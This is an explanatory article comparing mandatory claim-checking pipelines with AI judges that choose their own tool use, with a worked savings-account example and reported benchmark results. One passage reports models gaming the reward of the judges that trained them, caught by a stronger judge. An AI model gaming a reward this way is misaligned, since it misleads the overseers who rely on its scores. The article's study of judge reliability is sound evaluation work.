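# Mandatory verification pipelines and discretionary tool use by AI judges

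## What an AI judge checks, and who decides

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, ranks or accepts the output of another model. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human graders are slow, expensive and often disagree, while older automatic metrics score an output against fixed rules or a reference text, which works poorly for open-ended writing. A judge reads an output and a set of instructions, which may include a list of criteria or a reference answer. It then returns a verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two outputs, or a decision to accept or reject. Many judges can also search the web or run code before they decide. The people who build the judge can fix in advance when it uses these tools, or they can let the judge choose.

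Developers use the verdicts to compare models, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also lists monitoring AI agents and labelling and filtering data as uses. For example, *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions and answers on Canadian law, used a judge to score a sample of the answers on four dimensions and removed every item that scored 2 or below on any of them. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the model learns whatever earns it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), some models earned high scores from the judges that trained them, but a stronger judge found that they were gaming the reward. A judge that keeps passing one kind of false claim during training therefore teaches the model to make such claims, whereas passing a false claim during an evaluation makes only one score wrong.

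### An answer with five claims

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a savings account, and the answer contains five claims:

- the bank's founding year;
- that $1,000 at 4% interest, compounded yearly for ten years, becomes $1,400;
- a quotation from a named report;
- the output of a short code snippet;
- the opinion that the account suits most people.

The interest figure is false. Compounding gives 1,000 × 1.04¹⁰, which is $1,480.24. The $1,400 comes from simple interest, which adds $40 a year for ten years. This example assumes that the year, the quotation and the snippet's output are correct.

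A claim is one statement in an output that can be true or false by itself, and decomposition means splitting the output into claims before checking them. Under the decomposition prompt in *FineVerify* (2026), a method for verifying the answers of search agents, each statement must express exactly one requirement, be something outside evidence can show to be true or false, and make sense without the other statements. "It becomes $1,400" fails the last test because a checker who sees only those words can't tell what becomes $1,400 or how.

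A checkable claim is one that an available tool (search, code execution, a database lookup) could confirm or refute. A check is one use of a tool to test a claim, plus the judge's reading of the result. The definition includes the reading because a judge can run the right search and then misunderstand the page. The opinion that the account suits most people is not checkable, because none of these tools could settle it, so there are four checkable claims.

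Coverage is the share of an output's checkable claims that the judge actually checks. The detection rate is the share of false claims that the judge flags as false, and a false alarm is a true claim that it flags as false. Coverage and detection can come apart even in an answer this short: a judge that looks up the year, the quotation and the snippet's output reaches 75% coverage and, unless it happens to spot the interest figure unaided, a detection rate of zero. (Some work on judges that may decline to answer uses "coverage" for the share of cases on which the judge commits itself, which is a different quantity.)

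### What reading alone can miss

A judge gives a closed-book verdict when it runs no checks and relies on its own knowledge and the text it is given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents such a judge as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output being judged, C is any context that came with it, and ŷ is the verdict.

The quotation in the savings answer shows where this fails. The report may contain the quoted sentence, or the chatbot may have made it up. If x and C are the same in both cases, J can't tell them apart from its input, and whichever verdict it gives is wrong in one of them. J can otherwise rely only on what it remembers from its training data, which may have included the report. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) identifies two ways memory fails. The judge may never have learned the fact, which is likely for recent events,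 rare entities and specialist fields, or it may have the relevant knowledge and still produce a confident wrong verdict. In both cases, the wrong verdict looks just like a correct one.

The interest figure is a different problem because the text contains everything needed to refute it. A closed-book judge only has to do the multiplication, but it may skip that step or get it wrong. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) calls a criterion "mechanical" if a program could compute its truth from the response itself, as with word counts, format rules and arithmetic, and observes that judges that only read can struggle with these criteria. In a January 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues described judges without tools as assessing "linguistic plausibility", meaning how correct an answer looks. The $1,400 figure looks correct because 4% a year for ten years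 seems to add up to 40%.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures how much worse AI judges perform when they cannot see the source text. In one case, a user asked for the average price of adding a second floor to a house, and the system retrieved three passages but replied that they did not allow an estimate. The reply reads like sensible caution, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The paper also tested three judges with and without the source text on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark with a correct label for each item. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so guessing scores 0.5.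 The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a more expensive judge did not close this gap, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

This result should be read with caution. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the right document, but a judge with a search tool has to find it and may find the wrong one. In another of their tests, a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. They also work at a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar they had set beforehand, so their measurements deserve more trust than their theory. Judges can also do well without tools on some claims. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) gave GPT-5.4 95 claims from fields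 such as history, geography and medicine, and the model classified 96.8% of them correctly without any tool. The set is small, but the result suggests that judges without tools struggle mostly with claims that are not widely known to be true or false and can't be checked from the text alone.

### Policy, state and stopping point

For a judge that does gather evidence, You and colleagues replace the single function J with a process that runs in steps:

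- aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ). At step t the judge takes an action aₜ, such as a search or a run of a program. The policy π gives the probability of each action in the current state sₜ.
- oₜ = Ω(aₜ). The action returns a result oₜ: a web page, the output of the program, an error message.
- sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). An update rule u adds the action and its result to the state.
- ŷ = g(s_T). At the stopping point T, a final rule g turns everything gathered so far into the verdict.

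In the savings example, the starting state s₀ is the chatbot's answer plus the judge's instructions. If the first action is a program that computes 1,000 × 1.04¹⁰, the result is 1,480.24, and the next state contains the chatbot's answer, the program and that number. The judge can then act again or stop.

The designs differ in who sets the policy π and the stopping point T. In a mandatory pipeline, the designers set both before any output arrives. The pipeline extracts the claims from an answer, checks each one in turn, and stops at the end of the list. Longer answers get more checks, but no finding changes the next step. The best-known example is SAFE, a 2024 system that uses web search to verify the individual facts in a long answer.

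A discretionary judge decides for itself whether, what and how often to check. Here π is the language model. It reads the state and writes the next action, which may be to stop. For example, the prompt in *MERMAID* (2026) requires the fact-checking agent to return at each step either the name of a tool, with a reason and a query, or a final answer of true or false. FIRE, another fact-checker, likewise lets the model either give a label or request another search. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests an agent built on that pattern.

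In practice, this discretion is limited. Yang's agent gets at most eight rounds, and the judge that Liu and Wang trained can run at most three programs per response. For each criterion, that judge decides whether code would help. It learned from examples produced by a larger model, in which 58.9% of the judging runs used a program and the rest relied on reading.

A hybrid judge must check some kinds of claim and can decide whether to check the rest. In the formalism, one way to build it is to block the stopping action until the state holds a result for every claim of the required kinds. The system must enforce this block, because a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Yang's agent is prompted to start with web search and to prefer code for computational claims, but nothing stops it from answering if it skips the code, so it is a discretionary judge with advice rather than a hybrid.

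Most papers call judges with tools "agentic", but the term covers both mandatory pipelines and discretionary tool use. You et al. count a judge as agentic even if it runs the same retrieval step every time, as long as the result feeds into the verdict. They also distinguish a judge that plans its own checks after reading the output it is judging, then carries them out without changing the plan, from one that revises its procedure as results come in.

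### Four ways of choosing a tool

You et al. sort existing systems by how they select tools, from least to most adaptive. In a hand-labeled sample of 34 judges with tools, code execution and search were the most common interfaces, so most of the choices below are between running code, searching, and doing neither.

Fixed-rule selection uses a signal the designers picked in advance, such as the type of answer or the subject area. It is well suited to a router, the component that assigns an output or claim to a tool, or to no tool. Liu and Wang mention an example, RewardAgent, which sends the constraints in a user's instructions to a verifier that runs code.

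With evidence-triggered selection, the judge reads first and uses a tool only if the evidence it has seen seems insufficient. In the system of Badshah and colleagues, for example, the judge gives a closed-book verdict along with a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the system runs a web search and the judge tries again with the results, abstaining if it is still too unsure. Badshah and colleagues set both thresholds on examples with known answers, to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen level. The method is vulnerable to the silent failures they describe, since a judge that is confidently wrong never triggers the search. Calibration limits how often that happens across many cases but doesn't identify the cases where it does.

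In observation-guided selection, the judge uses the result of one tool call to choose the next. It might find that there are two versions of the named report and then search the other edition for the quotation. In active probing, the judge creates evidence, for example by running a new test on a program or clicking through an application to see whether it behaves as described.

### The savings answer under each design

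A mandatory pipeline begins by splitting the answer into its five claims. It searches for the founding year, looks for the quoted sentence in the report, runs the snippet, and computes the interest, where 1,480.24 against 1,400 exposes the error. Coverage is four out of four and the detection rate is one out of one. Then it reaches the opinion. The procedure has no provision for skipping a claim, so it searches for whether the account suits most people, finds some reviews, and attaches a label that means very little. (A designer could have the decomposition step drop opinions, at the risk that it also drops facts phrased like opinions.)

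Even when every claim is checked, the result depends on how the text was split into claims. If the decomposition step shortens the interest claim to "$1,000 at 4% for ten years becomes $1,400" and drops "compounded yearly", the check may well use simple interest and wrongly pass the claim. You et al. call this risk upstream lock-in, meaning that a flawed extraction constrains every later judgment.

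A discretionary judge might do better with fewer checks. It could read the whole answer, recognise the founding year, flag the arithmetic as doubtful, and write one program that computes the interest and runs the snippet. The program returns 1,480.24, not the $1,400 in the answer. If the task is only to accept or reject, the judge can stop there, after one tool call that covers two of the four checkable claims. On another run, the same judge might treat $1,400 as plausible, check only the year and the quotation, confirm both, and accept the answer. It would again have covered two of the four claims, but missed the only error.

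Suppose a hybrid's rule requires code for anything that a program can compute and a document lookup for anything in quotation marks. The router sends the interest figure and the snippet to the interpreter and the quotation to the report, and the judge chooses how to handle the founding year and the opinion. Coverage is at least three out of four, and the judge cannot accept the $1,400 without a check. The router is the weak point, because one that looks for digits would have missed the calculation if the chatbot had written that the money "grows by two fifths in a decade". In all three designs, matching the words proves that the quotation is real but leaves open whether the reasoning built on it is sound. *GRACE* ran into this limit with its legal answers.

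Researchers disagree about whether a judge that picks its own checks lets through more false claims than a procedure that checks everything. They also disagree about whether more checks make the final verdict more accurate, and the benchmark comparison by You and colleagues shows no uniform advantage for judges with tools and other agentic components. It is also unclear whether running fewer searches and programs justifies the errors a selective judge may miss, and which design is most reliable when fluent, confidently worded output leads a judge to skip checks.

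## The case for checking every claim

Supporters of mandatory pipelines say their main strength is that the judge never decides whether a claim needs a check. A judge that picks its own checks may skip the claims it is confidently wrong about. In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) noticed unwarranted confidence in models that could answer without searching, and tried requiring at least one search. A mandatory pipeline looks up the bank's founding year no matter how sure the judge is or how sure the chatbot sounded.

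A fixed procedure also leaves a complete record. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) describes a pipeline that gives every verifiable sub-claim a label and an explanation citing specific evidence. It stores each passage with its web address, a credibility rating for the publisher and the time of retrieval. Someone who disputes a verdict can find the claim and read the evidence for its label. If a discretionary judge's record has no entry for a claim, the reader can't tell whether the judge classed the claim as safe or overlooked it.

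Finally, checking every claim makes scores easier to compare. If two chatbots score 80% and 90% under the same procedure, the gap can't come from a judge that ran five searches on one answer and none on the other. This matters most to developers who rank models or use the scores as rewards.

### One fact at a time

The modern form of the procedure comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They wanted to grade biographies written by language models, and found that whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They split each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They then asked whether a chosen knowledge source, in their case English Wikipedia, supported each fact. For an answer y with a list of atomic facts A, the score is

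f(y) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / (number of facts in A).

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answered. Human annotators applied the method to biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Because human annotation was so laborious, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that estimated a model's score with an error below 2%.

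FActScore measures whether a named source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues chose this because sources can conflict and users trust different ones. But one Wikipedia page leaves out a lot. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this fact as unsupported because it isn't on Flaherty's page, although it is on the film's page. The score also doesn't count what an answer leaves out, so a model can do well by saying very little.

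### SAFE, step by step

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, addresses both problems. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A language model carries out each step, with Google Search as its only tool:

1. **Split.** The model breaks the answer into individual facts. According to Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, the prompt is FActScore's with a short task description added.
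2. **Make each fact self-contained.** The model rewrites vague references. "It becomes $1,400" turns into "$1,000 at 4% interest, compounded yearly for ten years, becomes $1,400". FActScore could skip this step because it already knew which page to read.
3. **Test relevance.** The model decides whether the fact bears on the user's question. An irrelevant fact gets that label and drops out of the score.
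4. **Search repeatedly.** The model writes a query, receives the results, and writes another query, five times by default.
5. **Rate.** The model reads all the results together and labels the fact as supported or not supported.

In step 4, the model words the queries but doesn't choose how many searches to run, so a famous date gets as many as an obscure quotation. If all five statements in the savings answer pass the relevance test, SAFE runs 25 searches.

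### Turning labels into a score

Wei and colleagues also added a measure of completeness to FActScore's precision. Let S be the number of facts rated supported and N the number rated not supported. K is the number of supported facts at which an answer counts as complete. Then

- precision P = S / (S + N);
- recall R = min(S / K, 1);
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a high value on one can't make up for a very low value on the other. The table shows F1@K for versions of the savings answer, with K set to 6.

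| Answer | S | N | P | R | F1@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four checkable claims, interest figure wrong | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Only the founding year | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Four checkable claims plus three more true facts | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Opinion included and rated not supported | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Interest claim lost during splitting | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

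FActScore would give a perfect score to both the one-fact answer and the answer whose false claim was left out. The one-fact answer ranks last under F1@6. The longest answer ranks first, though it contains the same wrong interest figure as the answer in the first row.

Song and colleagues consider this preference for length debatable because a short, accurate answer loses points whenever other models write more. Scoring precision alone favors shorter answers instead. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, the share of supported facts fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. Their experiments suggest that the model uses up its most reliable knowledge first.

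The choice of K also limits how comparable scores are. Song and colleagues set K for each kind of task to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers, which was 32 for one set of fact-seeking questions and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. In either case, adding a model that writes long answers can raise K and lower the other models' scores without any change in their answers. The labels on individual claims are safer to compare across studies than the F1@K scores.

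### How often SAFE agrees with people

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with those of human annotators on roughly 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the two agreed on 72% of them. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If that sample was typical, and if SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE rated about 93% of the facts correctly. The second assumption is generous because a model and a person can make the same mistake.

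The paper described this performance as superhuman. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of inflated claims, replied that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The annotators may also have had less information. Song and colleagues point out that the comparison used only biographies from FActScore, whose annotators worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web.

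Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 facts from the same biography task, and the majority label counted as correct. SAFE matched it on 84.5% of the facts and FActScore on 70.0%. This is consistent with the small error that Min and colleagues reported, because they compared a model's average score with that of annotators who used Wikipedia, and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average but not in a count of matching labels.

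In the same test, Zhao and colleagues' method, BAFE, reached 89.3%. It first compares every fact with a Wikipedia page, then runs a single web search for each fact the page doesn't support. The result comes from BAFE's designers and covers only biographies, but it suggests that SAFE's accuracy doesn't depend on its five searches. BAFE still checks every fact, so the result isn't evidence against doing so.

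### Calculations, code and citations

SAFE can only search for the $1,400 figure, and a search is a poor way to check a multiplication. *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023), an earlier pipeline, chooses the tool by the type of task. It sends factual statements to Google Search, with two queries each, and citations to Google Scholar. All tasks go through the same five stages: extract the claims, write queries, send the queries to a tool, collect the evidence, and decide whether claim and evidence agree.

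For a calculation, the query is a line of Python that tests whether the stated result is right. For the savings figure, it would test whether 1,000 × 1.04¹⁰, rounded to seven decimal places, equals 1,400. The program returns "False", and a single "False" fails the whole answer, whatever the judge's impression of the number. The test can be too strict. It would also reject the correct answer of $1,480.24, because the result to seven decimal places is 1,480.2442849. Chern and colleagues report a false alarm of this kind, in which FacTool rejected a division because the chatbot had rounded the answer to two decimal places.

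Code is harder to check because a new program usually comes without a list of correct outputs. FacTool has a model write three test inputs and three alternative solutions. It runs every solution on every input and treats the majority output as the expected one. The chatbot's program passes if it produces the expected output for every input. This method can fail when the alternative solutions share a mistake or the test inputs miss a case. In one task, none of the generated solutions converted zero to binary in the required format. In another, all the test strings were lowercase, so the tests could not expose errors in handling capitals.

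Chern and colleagues compared FacTool with the same models checking claims by reasoning alone. On general factual questions, their percentages imply that FacTool with GPT-4 caught 45 of the 56 false claims and raised 26 false alarms, while GPT-4 alone, given three worked examples, caught 34 and raised 25. The weaker ChatGPT caught 43 with FacTool and only 16 without tools or examples. Although ChatGPT alone missed 40 false claims, its overall accuracy was slightly higher than with FacTool (75.5% against 74.3%) because it raised 17 false alarms instead of 47. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore favor the version that missed far more false claims.

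The gap was largest for citations. Of the 186 citations ChatGPT had written, 153 had a wrong title, author or year. FacTool with GPT-4 flagged all 153, along with three correct ones. When GPT-4 relied on memory, with the same three examples as before, only 23% of the citations it accepted were correct.

These results support mandatory checks over verdicts from a judge without tools, but they don't compare mandatory checks with a judge that chooses its own. The models also date from 2023, and Yang's small test of GPT-5.4 without tools suggests that the gap on well-known facts has since narrowed. The argument for always running a calculation depends less on the model, because the program's answer isn't affected by how plausible the figure looks.

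FacTool's results on mathematics also show that wrong solutions can pass even when every calculation is checked. With GPT-4, it caught all 38 wrong calculations but passed 20 of the 53 wrong solutions. In one problem, a glass cost $5 and every second glass cost 60% of that, but the chatbot multiplied the number of glasses by 5. FacTool missed this mistake because it checks only whether calculations are done correctly, not whether they fit the problem.

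### Leaving opinions out

If SAFE searches to check whether the account suits most people, it will probably rate the opinion as not supported. This lowers the answer's score in the table from 0.60 to 0.55, even though the opinion isn't an error. Song and colleagues built VeriScore to avoid this problem by extracting only verifiable claims. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with identifying details such as time and place. VeriScore therefore excludes advice, fiction and subjective opinions.

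VeriScore also drops SAFE's rewriting step. The extracting model sees each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, plus any user question, so it can replace pronouns with the right names as it extracts claims. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query, and a model compares the claim with up to ten results. Three annotators compared VeriScore's and SAFE's claim lists for 120 texts, ranging from biographies to stories, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. Their complaints about SAFE included trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number", and overlapping claims that count the same information several times.

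The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because Song and colleagues saved time and money by leaving out its relevance test, the step meant to remove irrelevant claims. When they examined that test separately on 211 claims, it removed 11% of them. Of the removed claims, 58% were relevant, so a pipeline meant to check every claim was discarding some it should have kept.

Later work also filters for claims that evidence could settle. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI systems, put a similar filter in front of SAFE, prompting a model to judge whether a Google search could verify each statement. *Only Say What You Know* runs VeriScore with GPT-5. With such a filter, "checking every claim" means checking every claim that the extracting model considers checkable. The pipeline therefore contains one judgment about what to skip, which a model makes before the judge has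 formed a view of whether the claim is true.

### Checking an answer against the question

*FineVerify*, which Zhao and another group of colleagues published in 2026, applies the approach to search agents, which browse the web for short answers to complicated questions. It splits the question rather than the answer. If a question asks for a film from the 1980s that is the subject of a 2023 article whose author won a particular medal, each of these conditions becomes a sub-question.

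The agent attempts the question several times to produce candidate answers. For each candidate, the same model searches for evidence on every sub-question and labels the requirement supported, not found, or contradicted. A supported requirement counts as 1, and the other labels count as 0. The candidate's score is the average, and the highest score wins. If a candidate meets every requirement, the system stops and returns it. All candidates are checked against the same list, so one that scores 0.8 met more of the requirements than one that scores 0.6.

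With four attempts per question, the method raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 59.2% for a single attempt to 67.4%, and Gemini-3-flash's from 71.3% to 76.9%. Much of that gain comes from having four attempts to choose from. A better baseline asks the model to give each candidate one overall score, based on the share of requirements that the evidence supports. This reached 64.7% and 75.2%, so separate labels added 2.7 and 1.7 points. Asking the model to read all four candidates and write a final answer came even closer to the method's accuracy, at 66.3% and 76.8%. The method's advantage grew with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with sixteen, while the alternatives levelled off.

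The researchers also reviewed the intermediate steps by hand. All 30 of GPT-5-mini's sampled decompositions kept the requirements of the original question, as did 29 of Gemini-3-flash's 30. Human reviewers agreed with 114 of GPT-5-mini's 118 labels (96.6%) and 142 of Gemini-3-flash's 148 (95.9%).

Those percentages look better than the detection rates because most of the labels concern requirements that the candidate did meet. According to the reviewers, Gemini-3-flash's wrong candidates failed to meet 20 requirements, and the model missed four of these failures, or a fifth, by marking the requirements as supported. GPT-5-mini missed one of 35. The samples are small, with five wrong candidates per model, but they show that a verifier can run every check and still miss errors when it reads the evidence.

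The same audit provides one of the better arguments for checking everything. Gemini-3-flash labelled 81% of the requirements for wrong candidates as supported, and GPT-5-mini labelled 43%. When a wrong answer meets four out of five conditions, a judge that tests one condition at random will find the failure only one time in five. A discretionary judge can do better if it can tell which condition is doubtful, but supporters of mandatory checks distrust that kind of self-knowledge.

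The record can also help find errors in a benchmark. *FineVerify*'s labels led the researchers to ten among 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. In the question about the film, the verifier found no evidence that the article's author had won the medal. The author and the medallist were in fact different people with the same name. A single overall score would not have pointed to that condition. The researchers corrected these errors before computing the main results, and also report a separate, uncorrected set of questions. All the questions have short answers, so the results provide little evidence about long reports.

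### What the case assumes

The argument for mandatory checks depends on the list of claims being complete. A pipeline can't check a claim it failed to extract, and the final score doesn't show that the claim is missing. If the model omits the interest claim, the only error in the savings answer, when it splits that answer into claims, precision rises from 0.75 to 1.00 and F1@6 from 0.60 to 0.67. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a fact-checking system as a single agent, therefore tests extraction separately from the truth labels, with a measure that penalises both missing and surplus claims.

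The pipelines also assume that each claim can be judged separately. *EAVer* describes FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore as verifying claims independently, which makes them easy to run and audit but can lose the connections between claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search might confirm the victory and the reputation without establishing that one solidified the other. Averaging the labels also treats all facts as equally important, an assumption Min and colleagues state openly. In the savings answer, a wrong founding year would lower the score as much as the wrong interest figure, although only the interest figure could mislead someone about their money.

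Finally, the evidence has to exist in a form that the tool can find. Song and colleagues had people use Google's search results to label 320 claims from model answers. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. They were inconclusive for the other 42%, often because no result mentioned part of the claim or the link between its parts. For example, one claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no result mentioned the two together. When the researchers looked into 15 of the inconclusive claims, they confirmed one from the full web page and found weak evidence against another. Two were too vague to settle, and the other 11 remained unresolved.

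VeriScore labels both inconclusive and contradicted claims "unsupported", and *DeepFact* (2026) does the same when it compares fact-checking systems. A low score can therefore mean either that an answer contains many errors or that it covers matters that search results rarely spell out. Treating missing evidence as support is also risky. When *FineVerify* gave "not found" the same value as "supported", GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, which removed nearly all the benefit of checking.

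## The case for letting the judge choose its checks

Supporters of discretionary judges think that a pipeline like SAFE makes many unnecessary searches. Xie and colleagues argue that a judge can often assess a claim without searching, using common knowledge it learned in training. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, compare this with the way people trust their memory for everyday facts and look up specialised ones. They add that a needless search can do harm, because it may bring in irrelevant material.

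Supporters also point out that a good second query often depends on what the first one returned. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage says that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search for the claim's own wording may miss it. A judge that has read the other two passages can search for which country Alder is in, but nobody could have written that query beforehand. FacTool writes both of its queries before it sees any results. SAFE can base a query about Alder on earlier results, but it keeps searching even if its first query found enough evidence to decide the claim.

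Finally, supporters want the judge to focus its checks where the verdict is in doubt. In the savings answer, that means checking the interest figure rather than the founding year.

### FIRE's loop

FIRE takes one claim at a time, after another system has split up the answer. Xie and colleagues express its choice between answering and searching as

f(c, E, k) = a if the model is confident, and q if it is not.

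Here c is the claim, E is the evidence gathered so far, and k is the knowledge the model acquired in training. The output a is a final answer of true or false, and q is a query. When the model writes a query, FIRE sends it to Google, adds the returned snippets to E, and applies the rule again. After a fixed number of searches, FIRE switches to a prompt without the option to search, so the model must give a final answer.

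FIRE starts with no retrieved evidence (E), so its first decision depends only on the model's own knowledge (k). In the savings answer, the model might confirm the founding year without searching and search only for the quotation. Like SAFE, FIRE has no tool for calculating the interest. FIRE gives every claim a verdict, but claims the model judges from memory go unchecked, which lowers coverage.

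FIRE never calculates a confidence score, although the words "if the model is confident" suggest a threshold. Its prompt lists the search results so far as "knowledge" points. The model is supposed to answer if these points allow a confident decision and write a search query if they don't. The list is empty in the first round, so a model that followed the prompt literally would always search at least once. But GPT-4o-mini judged most of the claims in one test set without searching. When Xie and colleagues told it to leave its reasoning out of the output, it searched at least once for most of the same claims. The amount of checking therefore depended partly on the output format, which has nothing to do with whether a claim needs evidence.

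FIRE also needs a way to stop when further searches find nothing new. Xie and colleagues found that models kept sending nearly identical queries, even when told to look for something new. Repeated queries return much the same snippets, so the model is unlikely to decide differently in the next round. FIRE therefore uses a small language model to score the similarity of consecutive queries, with 0.9 as the threshold for a repeat. The loop ends after two similar queries or two similar sets of results in a row. This cut search spending on the development set by about a third without making the verdicts less accurate, while prompting the model for more varied queries didn't help.

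A model may stop searching because it has run out of new queries, even if it is still unsure. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) makes this point formally for search agents, defining τ(x) as the number of searches completed when the process ends on question x. The process may end because the agent chose to finish, reached a limit or triggered a safeguard against repetition, so stopping "need not be a calibrated confidence event". Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell why the process ended.

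To test whether letting the judge skip searches reduced its accuracy, Xie and colleagues forced GPT-4o-mini to search at least once or at least twice per claim. Requiring one search nearly doubled search spending, while F1 stayed at 0.67 for false claims and fell from 0.87 to 0.86 for true ones. Requiring two lowered the scores to 0.64 and 0.84. Xie and colleagues concluded that most of the claims were simple and that extra results could add noise. Someone mainly worried about missed errors could reach a different conclusion, because requiring one search raised the detection rate from 74% to 78%, though it also produced more false alarms.

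There is also some evidence that models already know much of what they are asked to check. With GPT-4o, FIRE did about as well without search as it did with search on two of three test sets, though clearly worse on the third. That result reflects the test sets as much as the model, and Xie and colleagues called for new ones with rarer and more complex claims.

Like FIRE, *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, lets its claim checker choose between searching and answering. It also gives the checker a list of questions for each claim. The checker should answer only when it has enough information for all the questions, which is a more concrete stopping rule than "if confident".

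Newer tests give mixed support for letting a judge ask for a second search. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested a FIRE-style agent that could request more evidence after a first round of retrieval. On 63 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark, the agent reached 47.6% accuracy, against 38.1% for a single retrieval, or six more correct verdicts. On 55 claims about climate, it reached 56.4%, against 60.0%, or two fewer correct verdicts. The second round also supplied more passages per claim, so the gain on AVeriTeC may come partly from the extra passages.

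Pavlíček and colleagues found less benefit in a larger comparison of several ways to let a 9-billion-parameter model decide what to search for next. When the evidence was easy to find, a single search returned all of it for 226 of 228 claims, so a second query could add little. When the model had to search full collections, accuracy dropped by 17 to 29 points, and none of the adaptive methods made up the loss. The Acme example shows that a follow-up query can be essential, but a small model may not write the right one.

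### Learning when to run code

FIRE relies on a prompt to decide when to use a tool. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge to make that decision. Their TIR-Judge has one tool, a Python interpreter. The judge writes out its reasoning, can write and run a program and read the output, and continues until it reaches a verdict. It can score one response, choose between two, or pick the best of several.

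An example from the TIR-Judge paper shows why code might help a judge. A user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals and containing the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a short program, which counted 58 Os in one response and 60 in the other and found lowercase letters in the second. TIR-Judge chose the first. Qwen3-8B, the model from which TIR-Judge was trained, counted by reading and got 23 and 20. It preferred the second response, partly because it judged 20 to be more than 23.

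TIR-Judge learned from about 26,000 examples with known preferred responses. Each attempt at a verdict earned a reward built from three parts, all equal to 0 or 1:

- Rc is 1 if the verdict is correct. When the judge scores responses one at a time, this means giving the better response the higher score.
- Rt is 1 if every program runs without error and the judge makes no more than three tool calls.
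- Rf is 1 if the output follows the required format. On prompts about safety and general helpfulness, it is 1 only if the judge also uses no tool.

The total is

R = Rc × (0.1 + 0.9 × I),

where I is 1 if Rt and Rf are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the reward for five possible attempts. It counts the tool condition as met when there is no program that could fail.

| Attempt | Rc | Rt | Rf | R |
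|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct verdict, one working program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maths, correct verdict, one program that crashes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Maths, wrong verdict, three working programs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety, correct verdict, no program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety, correct verdict, one working program | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

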